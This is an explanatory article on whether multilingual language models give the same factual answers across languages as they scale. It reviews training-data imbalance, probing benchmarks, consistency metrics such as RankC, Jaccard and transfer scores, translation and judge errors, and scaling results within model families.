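# Does scale make multilingual language models agree on one set of facts?

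## What would it mean for a model to have one set of facts?

A multilingual language model is a single program that has learned from text in many languages and can answer questions in all of them. Its answer to the same factual question can depend on the language of the question. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Kreeda Bharti, an Indian sports organisation whose only Wikipedia article is in Hindi. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, correctly answers 1992 when asked in Hindi when Kreeda Bharti was established, but often gives a wrong year when asked in Hebrew.

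A person who spoke both languages would not normally forget the date when switching between them. The same model answers both questions, so it must store the year in some form that it retrieves more reliably when asked in Hindi than in Hebrew. Piratla and colleagues think such errors are mostly scatter around the right year. Do models behave more like the bilingual person as they get larger?

The Kreeda Bharti question is closed-book, meaning that the model has to answer it without documents or web search. The facts a model can state this way are its parametric knowledge. Many assistants have a search tool that makes the date easy to find, but if they use it, we can't tell from a correct answer what the model itself retained. Hindi is the source language here, the language in which the fact mainly appears in the training text, and Hebrew is a target language, another language in which someone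 asks about it. The drop in accuracy from the source language to the target language is the cross-lingual gap. Cross-lingual consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same answer in different languages, whether or not the answer is right.

### How a fact gets into a model

Models process text as tokens, which are common words and fragments of rarer ones. English web text averages about 1.3 tokens per word, according to *Language Data Visualization*, a comparison of the resources available in each language by the research group EleutherAI. During training, the model is given a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers used to compute those probabilities, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

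Training does not record facts explicitly. If enough Hindi pages put 1992 near words about the founding of Kreeda Bharti, the adjustments lead the model to give 1992 a high probability in that context. Training doesn't require Hebrew words about the same founding to lead to the same year. That happens only if the Hebrew and Hindi phrasings end up using the same parameters, or if the model in effect translates between the two languages.

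Scale means the number of parameters in a model, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. Developers usually increase all three together, so it is hard to tell which one caused a change in the model's behavior.

### How unevenly the text is spread

Most models learn largely from filtered versions of Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of the web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the archive at over 300 billion pages, growing by 3 to 5 billion a month. Common Crawl classifies each page by the main language its software detects, and a language's share of pages can be very different from its share of speakers. Arabic has 4.1% of speakers but 0.7% of pages, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026).

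The mix of languages in a model's training text is even more lopsided. Developers rarely publish this mix, so *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimates it by having each model write 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and identifying the language of each passage. This assumes that a model's unprompted output resembles its training text. The table compares the estimates for Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 with the speaker and page shares from *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*.

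| Language | Speakers (%) | Common Crawl pages (%) | Llama 3.1 text, estimated (%) | Qwen 3 text, estimated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.5 | 42.1 | 92.3 | 73.4 |
| Chinese | 14.3 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 22.8 |
| Spanish | 6.8 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Russian | 3.1 | 6.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Japanese | 1.5 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

The percentages in the model columns are rough estimates. Takase and Honda checked the method against Llama 2, whose developers did publish the language mix, and got rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two sizes of the model. Those correlations are decent evidence that the method puts the languages in about the right order, but weaker evidence that the percentages are accurate.

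Many languages have very little web text. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes its open collection of web text as probably the largest of its kind. The collection holds about 30 trillion tokens in nearly 200 languages, including 16 trillion in English, 658 billion in Spanish and 3.2 billion in Basque, or roughly 5,000 English tokens for each Basque one. Languages with less text also tend to have a narrower range of sources. *FineWeb2* (2025), which documents another large web collection, reports that in 70% of its 1,868 pairings of a language with a script (a writing system), more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly Bible sites. A model can learn a good deal of grammar from scripture, but few facts such as when a sports organisation was founded.

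### Four outcomes

A model asked the same question in two languages may give the true answer in both. It may also give the same false answer in both, for example 1986 for Kreeda Bharti in Hindi and Hebrew, and a pure consistency score such as RankC, a later measure, will rate that as highly as the truth. Or it may give the true answer in Hindi and a poor guess in Hebrew, because it has less information in Hebrew. Finally, it may have learned different accounts from different texts. Russian schoolbooks commonly credit Alexander Popov with inventing radio, while English-language ones tend to name Guglielmo Marconi, so a model that names Popov in Russian and Marconi in English has reproduced its training text accurately in both languages.

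When a model gives different answers in two languages, it is hard to tell whether one is a poor guess or the two reflect rival accounts. These problems need different remedies. More text, or better sharing between languages, could fill in a missing date, while more text about radio would mostly add more of both accounts.

Agreement on correct answers is ambiguous too. A model might name the capital of France correctly in forty languages because it learned the fact once and can use it in any language, or because it learned it separately in each. *ECLEKTIC* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test based on this distinction. One of its examples is Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt into German, whose name is common on the German-language web and scarce elsewhere. If a model gives his name when asked in Korean, it very likely learned the fact from German text.

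That suggests a workable definition. A model has one set of facts if it can state any fact it can express in one language in every other language it handles, including languages in which nobody has written the fact down. Agreement about capital cities is weak evidence of this. A model could also meet the standard and still make many errors, as long as it made the same ones in every language. It is not obvious how the standard applies to the question of who invented radio, where giving everybody a single answer would mean picking a side. Presumably the better reply mentions both men in both languages.

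### The probes of 2020 and 2021

The worry that models fall well short of having one set of facts goes back to two studies of mBERT, a Google model trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. It is tiny by today's standards, with fewer than 200 million parameters, and it fills in blanks in a sentence instead of continuing it. Researchers had already found that BERT, the English-only version, could correctly complete sentences like "Paris is the capital of ___" often enough to look like a rough database. The two studies tried this in other languages.

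In *X-FACTR*, Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) wrote such prompts for 23 languages, from English to Ilokano. They tested mBERT and two other multilingual models on up to 1,000 facts from the open database Wikidata for each of 46 relations, such as place of birth and profession. Accuracy stayed below 15% even in English and Spanish, and below 5% in some languages with little text, such as Marathi and Yoruba. mBERT's correct answers also overlapped little between languages. Half of the facts it completed correctly in at least one language were correct in only one. Just 3% were correct in more than five, and in most of those the answer was part of the question, as when a product's name contains the name of the company that makes it. Even English and Dutch, the most similar pair, shared only 34% of their correct answers.

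Facts recalled in only one language tended to be ones mentioned mainly in that language's text. For example, when prompted in Chinese, mBERT correctly named Tencent as the developer of the messaging service Tencent QQ. In English, it answered "QQ", even though the prompt contained the word "Tencent".

Some of this was due to the test format. A fill-in-the-blank model has to determine how many tokens the answer contains, and when Jiang and colleagues supplied the right number, accuracy rose by an average of 75% in relative terms. A model that makes random errors on the task will miss different facts in different languages, which makes the measured overlap smaller than the overlap in what the model knows.

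Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021), in *Multilingual LAMA*, removed much of that problem. They gave mBERT a list of candidates of the right type for each relation, such as only cities for a birthplace, and took the one whose tokens had the highest average log-probability. Averaging kept long names from scoring lower just because of their length. Not every fact was available in translation, so they compared each of their 53 languages with English on the same facts. mBERT did reasonably well in 21 languages, but in the other 32 it scored below 60% of its English level, and in the worst case around 20%. Poor translation does not seem to explain this, because on 14 languages that both teams covered, their machine-translated prompts did about as well as the ones Jiang and colleagues had written by hand.

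mBERT's wrong answers followed a pattern. For prompts of the form "X was created in ___", its most frequent answer was Japan in English, Germany in German, Italy in Italian and the Netherlands in Dutch, although the underlying facts were the same. This is probably because a model that hasn't learned a particular fact defaults to answers that are common in the language, and Italian text, for example, mentions Italy a lot. Different answers across languages can therefore result from the model not having learned a fact, rather than having learned conflicting facts.

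Kassner and colleagues also took a majority vote over mBERT's answers in all the languages. The vote was correct 41.1% of the time, compared with 35.0% for mBERT in English alone. If the languages had drawn on one common store of facts, the vote would have added nothing. The gain means that mBERT could correctly answer some questions in other languages that it got wrong in English, the language with the most training data.

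### What scale might change

Neither study varied scale, but Jiang and colleagues proposed two explanations for the weak results in small languages, with different implications for scale. The training text in those languages may have been too thin, or the model may have lacked the capacity to retain facts that were in the text. If capacity was the limit, larger models should do better almost automatically. English-only BERT's results gave some support to this explanation. It scored 38.5% on the facts, while mBERT, asked in English, scored 35.0%, as one would expect if a hundred languages were sharing the same parameters. But Jiang and colleagues found that mBERT did better than the single-language models in Dutch, Spanish and Greek, and suspected that differences in training text mattered more.

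Sharing facts across languages also saves parameters, because a model that has to predict text in a hundred languages can attach a founding date to the organisation once instead of to each of its names. Piratla and colleagues cite a growing body of work that finds language-independent concepts inside models. But greater size could reduce this sharing, since a model with parameters to spare has room to store facts separately for Hindi and Hebrew. Reasoning alone does not settle which effect is stronger.

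More data should help in one respect. Even if each language's share of the training text stays the same, a current model will be trained on many more facts in many more languages than mBERT was. The 1.8% of Llama 3.1's training text that is Japanese, for example, comes to some 274 billion tokens by Takase and Honda's estimate.

However, the share of text in each language changes over time, and not always towards balance. Between the second and third releases of the HPLT collection, English grew from 3.9 to 16 trillion tokens, while all other languages together grew from 7.2 to 13 trillion. This is partly because Oepen and colleagues removed duplicates more thoroughly in most other languages than in English. Still, a developer who looks for more text will find much of it in English. More crawling also won't find a Hebrew page on Kreeda Bharti if nobody has written one. To answer a question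 about it in Hebrew, the model has to use what it learned in Hindi, which means treating the Hebrew and Hindi spellings as names of one organisation even though they share no letters. This is not trivial even within a single script. mBERT, for example, has one token for "Hamburg" but splits the French "Hambourg" in two.

The case for convergence looks weakest for contested facts. Training rewards a model for predicting text accurately, so if Russian and English texts disagree about who invented radio, accurate prediction means giving different answers in the two languages. Other things being equal, a larger model should get better at matching each language's answer.

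## How is agreement between languages measured?

Researchers measure agreement between languages in several ways, and a model can improve on one measure while standing still on another. An invented example makes the differences easier to follow. A small model and a large model each answer the same 100 questions in English and in Hindi, with these results:

| Outcome | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
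| Right in both languages | 10 | 62 |
| Right only in English | 20 | 18 |
| Right only in Hindi | 10 | 8 |
| Same wrong answer in both | 15 | 3 |
| Different wrong answers | 45 | 9 |

Of 100 questions, the small model answers 30 correctly in English and 20 in Hindi, and the large model answers 80 and 70. If English is the source language, both have a cross-lingual gap of 10 points. But the gap only compares totals, so a model that got 50 questions right in English and the other 50 right in Hindi would have no gap.

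### Overlap of correct answers

The Jaccard index, a standard measure of how much two sets overlap, depends on which questions the model gets right in each language:

Jaccard index = right in both languages ÷ right in at least one

Jiang and colleagues used this measure to compare mBERT's correct answers in English and Dutch. In the example, the index rises from 0.25 (10/40) to 0.70 (62/88).

The rise in the index does not show that the large model shares far more knowledge between English and Hindi. The index would have risen about as much if the two languages shared nothing, because a model with more correct answers in each language will have more of them in common by chance. If success in Hindi were unrelated to success in English, the small model would be right in both languages on about 6 questions (20% of 30) and the large one on about 56 (70% of 80), giving Jaccard indices of 0.14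 and 0.60.

The index also excludes matching wrong answers, even though the same stored information may have produced both. Total agreement, the share of questions with the same answer in both languages, includes them. In the example, total agreement rises from 25% to 65%.

Total agreement between languages can be misleading, particularly on multiple-choice tests. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) points out that a model that always picked the same option would score 100%. It also warns against dropping replies without a usable answer, because this inflates the score.

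### RankC

*Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) proposes RankC, a score designed to measure agreement independently of accuracy. It compares how a model ranks a fixed list of candidate answers in two languages.

For a question with N candidates, they sort the candidates from most to least probable, once in each language. They then compare the top candidate in the two lists, the top two, the top three and so on, down to the full lists. P(j) is the share of the top j candidates that the lists have in common, in any order:

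P(j) = candidates in both top-j lists ÷ j

RankC for the question is a weighted average of these shares:

RankC = w(1) × P(1) + w(2) × P(2) + … + w(N) × P(N)

w(j) = e^(N − j) ÷ (e^(N − 1) + e^(N − 2) + … + e^0)

The weights sum to 1, and each is about 37% of the one before, so the top of the ranking matters most. Qi and colleagues also tried weights that fall more slowly, but chose the steeper ones partly because they made the most consistent pairs of languages stand out in a chart. The score for a pair of languages is the mean over all questions.

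The RankC paper gives the example of a question about the original language of *The Godfather*. With three candidates, the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The model ranks the candidates Italian, English, Russian in English and Italian, Russian, English in Spanish. The first choices match, so P(1) is 1. The top two share only Italian, so P(2) is 1/2. P(3) is 1 because both lists contain all three candidates. RankC is therefore 0.665 + 0.245/2 + 0.090, or 0.878. The correct answer is English, so the model is wrong in both languages, but this doesn't affect the score.

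If the Spanish ranking were instead English, Italian, Russian, the first choices would differ but the top two would be the same pair in a different order, so RankC would be 0.245 + 0.090 = 0.335. Swapping the top two candidates lowers the score far more than swapping the last two.

The questions Qi and colleagues used have about ten candidate answers each, which makes average RankC scores harder to interpret. With ten candidates, RankC is at least 0.79 if the first choices match and at most 0.37 if they differ. Two unrelated rankings score about 0.16 on average. Qi and colleagues call two languages highly consistent if their average is around 0.63 or higher, but at 0.63 the first choices could match on anywhere from 41% to 80% of the questions. Low averages are more informative. BLOOM-3b, an open model from 2022 with 3 billion parameters, averages 0.25 across its language pairs, so its first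 choices matched on at most about a third of the questions.

RankC also requires the probability of every candidate. Piratla and colleagues note that the developers of flagship models do not provide these probabilities. RankC is therefore mostly limited to models with downloadable weights. Researchers still use it for those models, for example in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026).

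### The same facts in every language

RankC only works if every candidate answer exists in every language. The collections by Jiang and colleagues and by Kassner and colleagues did not meet this condition. Their questions varied by language, so the scores for English and Dutch and for English and Yoruba might be based on different facts. From these collections, Qi and colleagues kept only the questions whose prompt and candidates had a version in every language. The result, BMLAMA (Balanced Multilingual LAMA), has one version with 6,792 questions in 17 languages and another with 3,070 questions in 53.

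This makes BMLAMA good for comparing pairs of languages, for instance to check whether a model's Spanish answers match its English ones more often than its Greek answers do. It is weaker evidence about whether facts pass from one language to another. Its facts come from Wikidata, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the facts are probably more relevant to the Western world. Requiring every name to exist in 53 languages presumably favours famous subjects as well. A model may have learned famous facts separately in each language, which is why Goldman and colleagues object to translated collections.

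The candidates for "Steve Jobs worked for ___" include Apple, Google and Microsoft, but also implausible answers such as Alexandria, Germany and Berlin. Whether a model ranks Berlin above Alexandria hardly matters, and the steeply falling weights keep such differences from affecting RankC much.

### Facts from a single language

ECLeKTic, a test by Goldman and colleagues, instead uses facts that appear mainly in one language. The researchers sampled 100 articles in each of 12 languages from a July 2023 copy of Wikipedia. Each article had at least 200 characters, at least 100 views that year and no counterpart in the other 11 languages. Gemini wrote a question and answer from the first ten sentences of each article. Human annotators removed questions that a reader could not answer without the article in view, and questions about general knowledge, such as science. Software translated the rest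 into the other 11 languages. A second group of annotators corrected the translations, using English as an intermediate language because people who can check Korean against Hebrew, for example, are hard to find.

Of the 1,200 articles, 384 led to a question in the final test. With all translations, that makes 4,608 versions. Goldman and colleagues report two scores, which they average over questions and languages:

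Overall success = right in both source and target language ÷ all questions

Transfer score = right in both source and target language ÷ right in source language

Overall success is the accuracy in the source language multiplied by the transfer score. It can therefore rise because a model gets more facts right in their source language, or because it gets more of those same facts right in other languages. The transfer score doesn't account for accuracy in the source language, so a weak model can score highly. A model that got only five of the 384 facts right in their source language, but got those five right in every other language too, would have a perfect transfer score and an overall success of 1.3%.

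Scores for individual language pairs are noisy. German contributes only 16 questions, so Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score of 100% from German to Indonesian is based on at most 16 facts.

The test's central assumption is that a missing Wikipedia article means little or no training text on the subject in that language. Goldman and colleagues argue that if speakers of a language were interested in a subject, somebody would probably have written the article. They also assume that the models have seen the source article, probably several times, because developers tend to repeat Wikipedia in their training text.

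The assumption about missing text fails for at least some questions. One Hindi question asks which part of the goddess's body fell at Pavagadh, a pilgrimage site in Gujarat. Models answer it correctly in almost every language, but Piratla and colleagues found that web pages in English and Korean also mention Pavagadh. If such pages explained most of the correct answers, models should do better on subjects that appear on the web in more languages. Piratla and colleagues looked for this pattern in six languages with different scripts and found little sign of it. Such pages are therefore probably not the main explanation, although whether a language's web pages mention a name is a crude measure of how much information they contain about a fact.

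Goldman and colleagues ran their own check with 964 questions from heavily viewed articles that were missing in at least one of the 12 languages. The models ranked in the same order by overall success, which eases the concern that obscure subjects might behave differently from popular ones. The check doesn't test the assumption about missing text, because these questions also depend on it.

The test also becomes less reliable over time. Volunteers keep adding Wikipedia articles, and Goldman and colleagues have put the questions and answers online in all 12 languages. A model built since then may have been trained on the answer in Korean, and if so, a correct reply in Korean is no evidence that the model transferred the fact from another language.

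### How much agreement does accuracy explain?

In the invented example, agreement rose from 25 to 65 questions, but so did accuracy. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, proposed a test that separates the two. They sort pairs of answers to the same question into three groups: both right, one right and both wrong. For a baseline, they measure how often the answers agree within each group. They then calculate how much agreement a new method would produce if it changed only the sizes of the groups:

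Expected agreement = sum over the three groups of (baseline agreement rate in the group × the group's share under the new method)

Accuracy does not explain any agreement above this level. Diskind and colleagues designed the test to compare ways of prompting one model, but the same arithmetic can compare a small model with a large one. In the example, the small model's answers agree on all the questions it gets right in both languages, on none of those it gets right in only one, and on 15 of the 60 (25%) it gets wrong in both. The large model has 62, 26 and 12 questions in these groups. Its expected agreement is 62 + 0 + 0.25 × 12, or 65 questions, which equals its actual agreement, so by this test accuracy explains the entire increase.

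Agreement can also rise more than accuracy alone predicts. With one of the prompting methods Diskind and colleagues tried, it rose from 49.8% to 74.1%, compared with a predicted 68.1%. They confirmed the difference with a Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, which compares agreement rates within each group and pools the results, and with a logistic regression that holds the group constant.

However, the test can miss the change that matters most to the question of scale. Two right answers nearly always agree, and a right answer never agrees with a wrong one, so only pairs of wrong answers can raise agreement above the expected level. If a larger model became able to state in Hindi what it had learned from English text, it would answer more questions correctly in both languages instead of just one, but the extra agreement would be attributed to accuracy.

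Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, use a different adjustment, κp, which starts from the accuracy in each language separately. Its full version uses the probabilities a model gives to each option. For a model that simply picks one of C options, with accuracies a and b in the two languages, it comes to this:

κp = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

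Expected agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) ÷ (C − 1)

The first term in the expected agreement is the chance that two unrelated answers are both right. The second is the chance that both are the same wrong option. If the 100 questions had four options each, the expected agreement would be 24.7% for the small model and 58% for the large one. Their observed agreement is 25% and 65%, so κp would be almost 0 for the small model and 0.17 for the large one. By this measure, the large model's answers in different languages agree more than its accuracy explains.

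Both calculations are correct, but Diskind and colleagues take as given how many questions a model gets right in both languages, whereas κp takes only the two accuracies as given, so extra overlap among right answers raises it. That makes κp more useful for finding out whether languages share facts, but it can't prove that they do, because some questions are easier than others in every language. A model that had learned English and Hindi facts entirely separately would tend to know the capital of France in both and the founding date of a minor sports club in neither, which would raise κp without any sharing. ECLeKTic avoids much of this problem by choosing facts that a model is unlikely to have learned separately in two languages.

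### One word for several quantities

Papers on this subject use the same words for different measures, and comparing their numbers without checking the definitions can lead to large mistakes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, use "consistency" for the Jaccard index of correct answers, and explain in a footnote that this is stricter than mere agreement. Diskind and colleagues use the word for pairs of answers that match, right or wrong. "Transfer" is just as slippery. This is what the different usages would give for the large model in the example if all the facts came from English text:

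| Term | Used by | What it measures | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Liu and colleagues | Right in both ÷ right in at least one | 70% |
| Consistency | Diskind and colleagues | Same answer in both, right or wrong | 65% |
| Transfer score | Goldman and colleagues | Right in both ÷ right in source language | 78% |
| Transfer score | Piratla and colleagues | Right in both ÷ all questions | 62% |
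| Knowledge transfer | Diskind and colleagues | Right in target language ÷ all questions | 70% |

Two papers that test models on ECLeKTic use "transfer score" for different measures. Piratla and colleagues give Gemini 2.5 Flash a transfer score of 40.2%, but this is what Goldman and colleagues call overall success. Goldman and colleagues calculate the transfer score by dividing overall success by the model's accuracy in the source language. That accuracy is 59.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so its transfer score by their definition is about 67%, higher than the 62.3% they reported for its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

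Other papers use "accuracy" and "consistency" in still other senses. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) uses "Top@1 accuracy" for how often a model's first choices match across languages, whether or not they are correct. *Evaluating Knowledge-based Cross-lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2024) measures "semantic consistency" by converting each answer into a list of numbers with LaBSE, a model that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, and calculating how close the lists are. The correct answers in the paper's 12 languages score only 0.849 when compared this way, so a model that answered everything correctly would still appear inconsistent. The paper also measures "accuracy consistency", the correlation between a model's accuracy scores in two languages, which can be high even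 if its wrong answers never match.

### Errors that look like disagreement

A model may answer two versions of a question differently because the translation changed the question. Piratla and colleagues looked at some ECLeKTic questions on which a model's answers in two languages still differed after repeated tries, and found translation errors. In the Chinese version of one question, the name of the Rock Basement festival translated back into English as "Rock Cellar". The error disappeared when they put the proper name into the question. Humans checked ECLeKTic at every stage, so benchmarks that rely on machine translation alone probably have more such errors.

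Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, found that accuracy dropped measurably on mistranslated questions, even after allowing for flaws in the English original and for whether the model had answered the English version correctly. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, first found an unexpected gap between languages on MGSM, a mathematics test in several languages, even where training text is plentiful. They then discovered that translation errors in the test, and inconsistencies in how software extracted the final answer from a model's reply, had distorted the results.

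Bad translation can also make a question easier. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) shows that when software translates a question and its answer options separately, the grammatical gender of a word can reveal the correct answer. The model then looks more knowledgeable in the target language than it is.

Still, translation can't explain everything. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports a manual review of a large Qwen 3 model's errors on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge. In Bengali and Chinese, over 96% of the errors came from gaps in knowledge, not from misunderstanding the question. This suggests that strong models read questions well in these two languages, but the review covered only one model, and a model can understand a mistranslated question and still give an answer that the test counts as wrong.

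Names cause trouble even in good translations. An Israeli who asks about "Survivor" in Hebrew probably means the Israeli version of the television show, but the same question in English suggests the American one. Goldman and colleagues' annotators clarified such names, writing "the Israeli adaption of Survivor" and identifying "Ambev" as a Brazilian brewing company. Names in answers also cause scoring errors. Liu and colleagues check whether a reply contains the expected name, so they count a correct reply as wrong if it spells the name differently. This probably happens most with foreign names, which often have several spellings in another script.

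To avoid such spelling problems, many researchers have another language model judge the answers. Goldman and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash and gave it a translation of the relevant Wikipedia passage. Piratla and colleagues checked their own judge by hand and found it largely accurate in English but slightly worse in other languages. They also ran a test that didn't depend on the judge, using only the questions whose answer is a year (about 18% of ECLeKTic), because a simple program can compare years. Diskind and colleagues checked 100 of their judge's decisions in various languages and found them all correct. This is encouraging, but a judge with an error rate of about 3% could still get all 100 right, and the sample has only a handful of cases per language.

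Judges do much worse on some other tasks. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five models as judges in 25 languages and measured how consistent their judgments were across languages. Consistency averaged about 0.3, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and was especially poor in languages with little text. A review of the field, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), lists a case in which GPT-4o's agreement with human raters on quality was only 0.03 on a similar scale. Comparing an answer with a known correct one should be easier than rating quality, so these figures probably overstate the problem for factual questions. But judging errors can still make a model look less consistent than it is. If a judge wrongly rejected one in twenty of the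 large model's correct Hindi answers in the example, the model's Jaccard index would fall from 0.70 to 0.67.

Chance also produces apparent disagreement. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time in both languages. If researchers ask it once in each, the expected transfer score is 80%, even though the model is equally reliable in both.

Translation errors matter more as models improve. A weak model gets so many questions wrong that a few bad translations hardly affect its score. But if errors make the expected answer unreachable for 5% of the target-language questions, even a model with perfect transfer will score only 95%. On a chart of transfer against model size, the curve would flatten near that limit, and scale would seem to have stopped helping.

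## Do bigger models in the same family agree more across languages?

To isolate the effect of size, researchers compare models from the same family, which one developer builds to a similar design and releases in several sizes. These models differ mainly in their number of parameters, though often in other ways too. Most developers of flagship models keep parameter counts secret, so nearly all of this evidence comes from models with downloadable weights.

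Larger models in a family usually answer more questions correctly in every language. Studies seem to contradict each other on whether more of these models' factual knowledge also transfers from one language to another.

### Up to 13 billion parameters

The pessimistic view goes back to Qi and colleagues, who tested BLOOM, a family of models trained on the same collection of text. Between 560 million and 3 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 21.1% to 26.0%, while average RankC rose only from 0.231 to 0.252. A 7.1-billion-parameter model, reported in their appendix, reached 27.8% and 0.263. They concluded that size improves accuracy but not consistency, and that inconsistency might persist in very large models.

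That conclusion is a bit stronger than the numbers support. RankC rose at every step, and because two unrelated rankings score about 0.16, the score above that baseline grew from 0.07 to 0.10. More importantly, BLOOM was officially trained on only seven of the 17 languages in the test, so only 21 of the 136 language pairs consist of two official training languages. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose by 16 points in Spanish and 15 in Vietnamese, but by 1 in Greek and hardly at all in Hungarian. Extra parameters can't do much for a language with almost no training text, so an average over all pairs was bound to rise slowly.

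Qi and colleagues suggested that facts spread between languages mainly through shared tokens. If so, a bigger model with the same list of tokens would not agree more across languages. In BLOOM-7.1b, the RankC of a language pair had a correlation of 0.69 with the share of tokens that the two languages have in common in the test questions. But shared tokens can't fully explain the results, because models within newer families also share a token list, and their agreement does rise with size.

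Liu and colleagues compared three model sizes in each of four families: Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and OLMo 2, which the Allen Institute for AI trained mainly on English. They tested the models on KLAR, a set of 2,619 facts in 17 languages and eight scripts. Each prompt began with three solved examples of the same kind of question.

These results allow a rough correction for accuracy. Gemma 3 1B is right 51% of the time on average. If its accuracy in each language were independent, a correct answer in Turkish would leave the chance of a correct answer in Korean at 51%. On average across language pairs, the chance is actually 68%, which is 35% of the way from 51% to 100%. For the 12-billion-parameter model, a correct answer in one language raises the chance in another from 73% to 88%, which is 56% of the way to 100%. These shares are in the table's "agreement beyond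 accuracy" column, which, like the column before it, is calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Average accuracy | Right in both languages | Jaccard index | Right in second language if right in first | Agreement beyond accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 51% | 35% | 0.51 | 68% | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66% | 54% | 0.70 | 83% | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73% | 64% | 0.78 | 88% | 0.56 |
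| Llama 3.2 1B | 53% | 38% | 0.54 | 71% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65% | 53% | 0.68 | 81% | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 60% | 0.74 | 85% | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 48% | 32% | 0.49 | 66% | 0.35 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 59% | 45% | 0.60 | 76% | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 65% | 52% | 0.67 | 80% | 0.44 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 27% | 12% | 0.27 | 44% | 0.23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 38% | 20% | 0.35 | 53% | 0.24 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 43% | 24% | 0.39 | 57% | 0.24 |

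The Jaccard index rises with scale in all four families, but agreement beyond accuracy rises only in the three multilingual ones. OLMo's larger models answer more questions correctly in each language, but a correct answer in one language predicts a correct answer in another no better than it did at 1 billion parameters. When Liu and colleagues added the subject's English name to each question, the Jaccard index of the 13-billion-parameter model rose from 0.39 to 0.55, so the model had stored some of the facts it had failed to recall.

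Like κp, agreement beyond accuracy can't prove sharing, because a model could have learned many of KLAR's facts separately in each language.

Differences in training also complicate the comparison. Google trained the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on 2 trillion tokens and the 12-billion one on 12 trillion. Meta made the two small Llama models by cutting down the 8-billion one and training what remained with the help of larger models. Qwen 3 probably offers the cleanest comparison, since Alibaba reports the same figure, 36 trillion tokens, for the whole family. Its agreement beyond accuracy rose from 0.35 to 0.44 with nearly five times the parameters. Gemma's rose by 0.14 between 1 and 4 billion parameters, while its training text doubled. More parameters therefore seem to help even when the amount of text stays the same, but some of Gemma's larger gain presumably comes from the additional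 text.

### Facts that have to cross over

The results look less encouraging for facts that appear mainly in one language. Goldman and colleagues ran ECLeKTic on seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Overall success improved with almost every increase in size. The transfer score, which counts only facts the model knows in the source language, rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, but the fivefold increase to 72 billion added only about 7 points. They concluded that the biggest models do better mostly because they know more facts in the source language, while the share they can transfer to other languages rises only slightly.

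Qwen 2.5's 7-point gain on ECLeKTic from 14 to 72 billion parameters is a smaller improvement than Liu and colleagues' results would predict, even when both are expressed as a share of failures removed. In the three multilingual families they tested, each doubling of size removed roughly 15 to 25% of the cases where a model was right in one language but wrong in another. At that rate, going from 14 to 72 billion parameters would remove between a third and a half of them. On ECLeKTic, even GPT-4o, the model with the best transfer score, failed to carry over 33% of the facts it got right in one language. If Qwen 2.5 72B did no better, the 14-billion model failed on at least 40%, and the 7-point gain removed less than a fifth of its failures.

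The transfer score may still understate how much the biggest models improve, because it covers a different set of questions for each model. Suppose a 14-billion-parameter model answers 80 questions correctly in their source language and 30 of those correctly in Korean, a transfer score of 37.5%. A 72-billion-parameter model answers the same 80 correctly in the source language and 44 of them in Korean, which is 55%. But it also answers another 40 questions, about more obscure facts, correctly in the source language and only 9 of those in Korean, so its transfer score is 53 out of 120, or 44%. The score rises by 7 points, although transfer on the original 80 questions improves by 17.5. An effect like this is likely, because facts that only the bigger model has learned are probably ones it learned weakly, but its size is unknown. Limiting the comparison to questions that every model size answers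 correctly in the source language would remove it.

At the other end of the range, transfer scores are less certain because they are based on few facts. Qwen 2.5 7B had an overall success of 2.8% and a transfer score of 23.5%, which means it knew only about 46 of the 384 facts in their source language. Goldman and colleagues give that transfer score a margin of 3.7 points either way. The steep early part of the curve comes from models that know even fewer facts, so its exact shape is uncertain.

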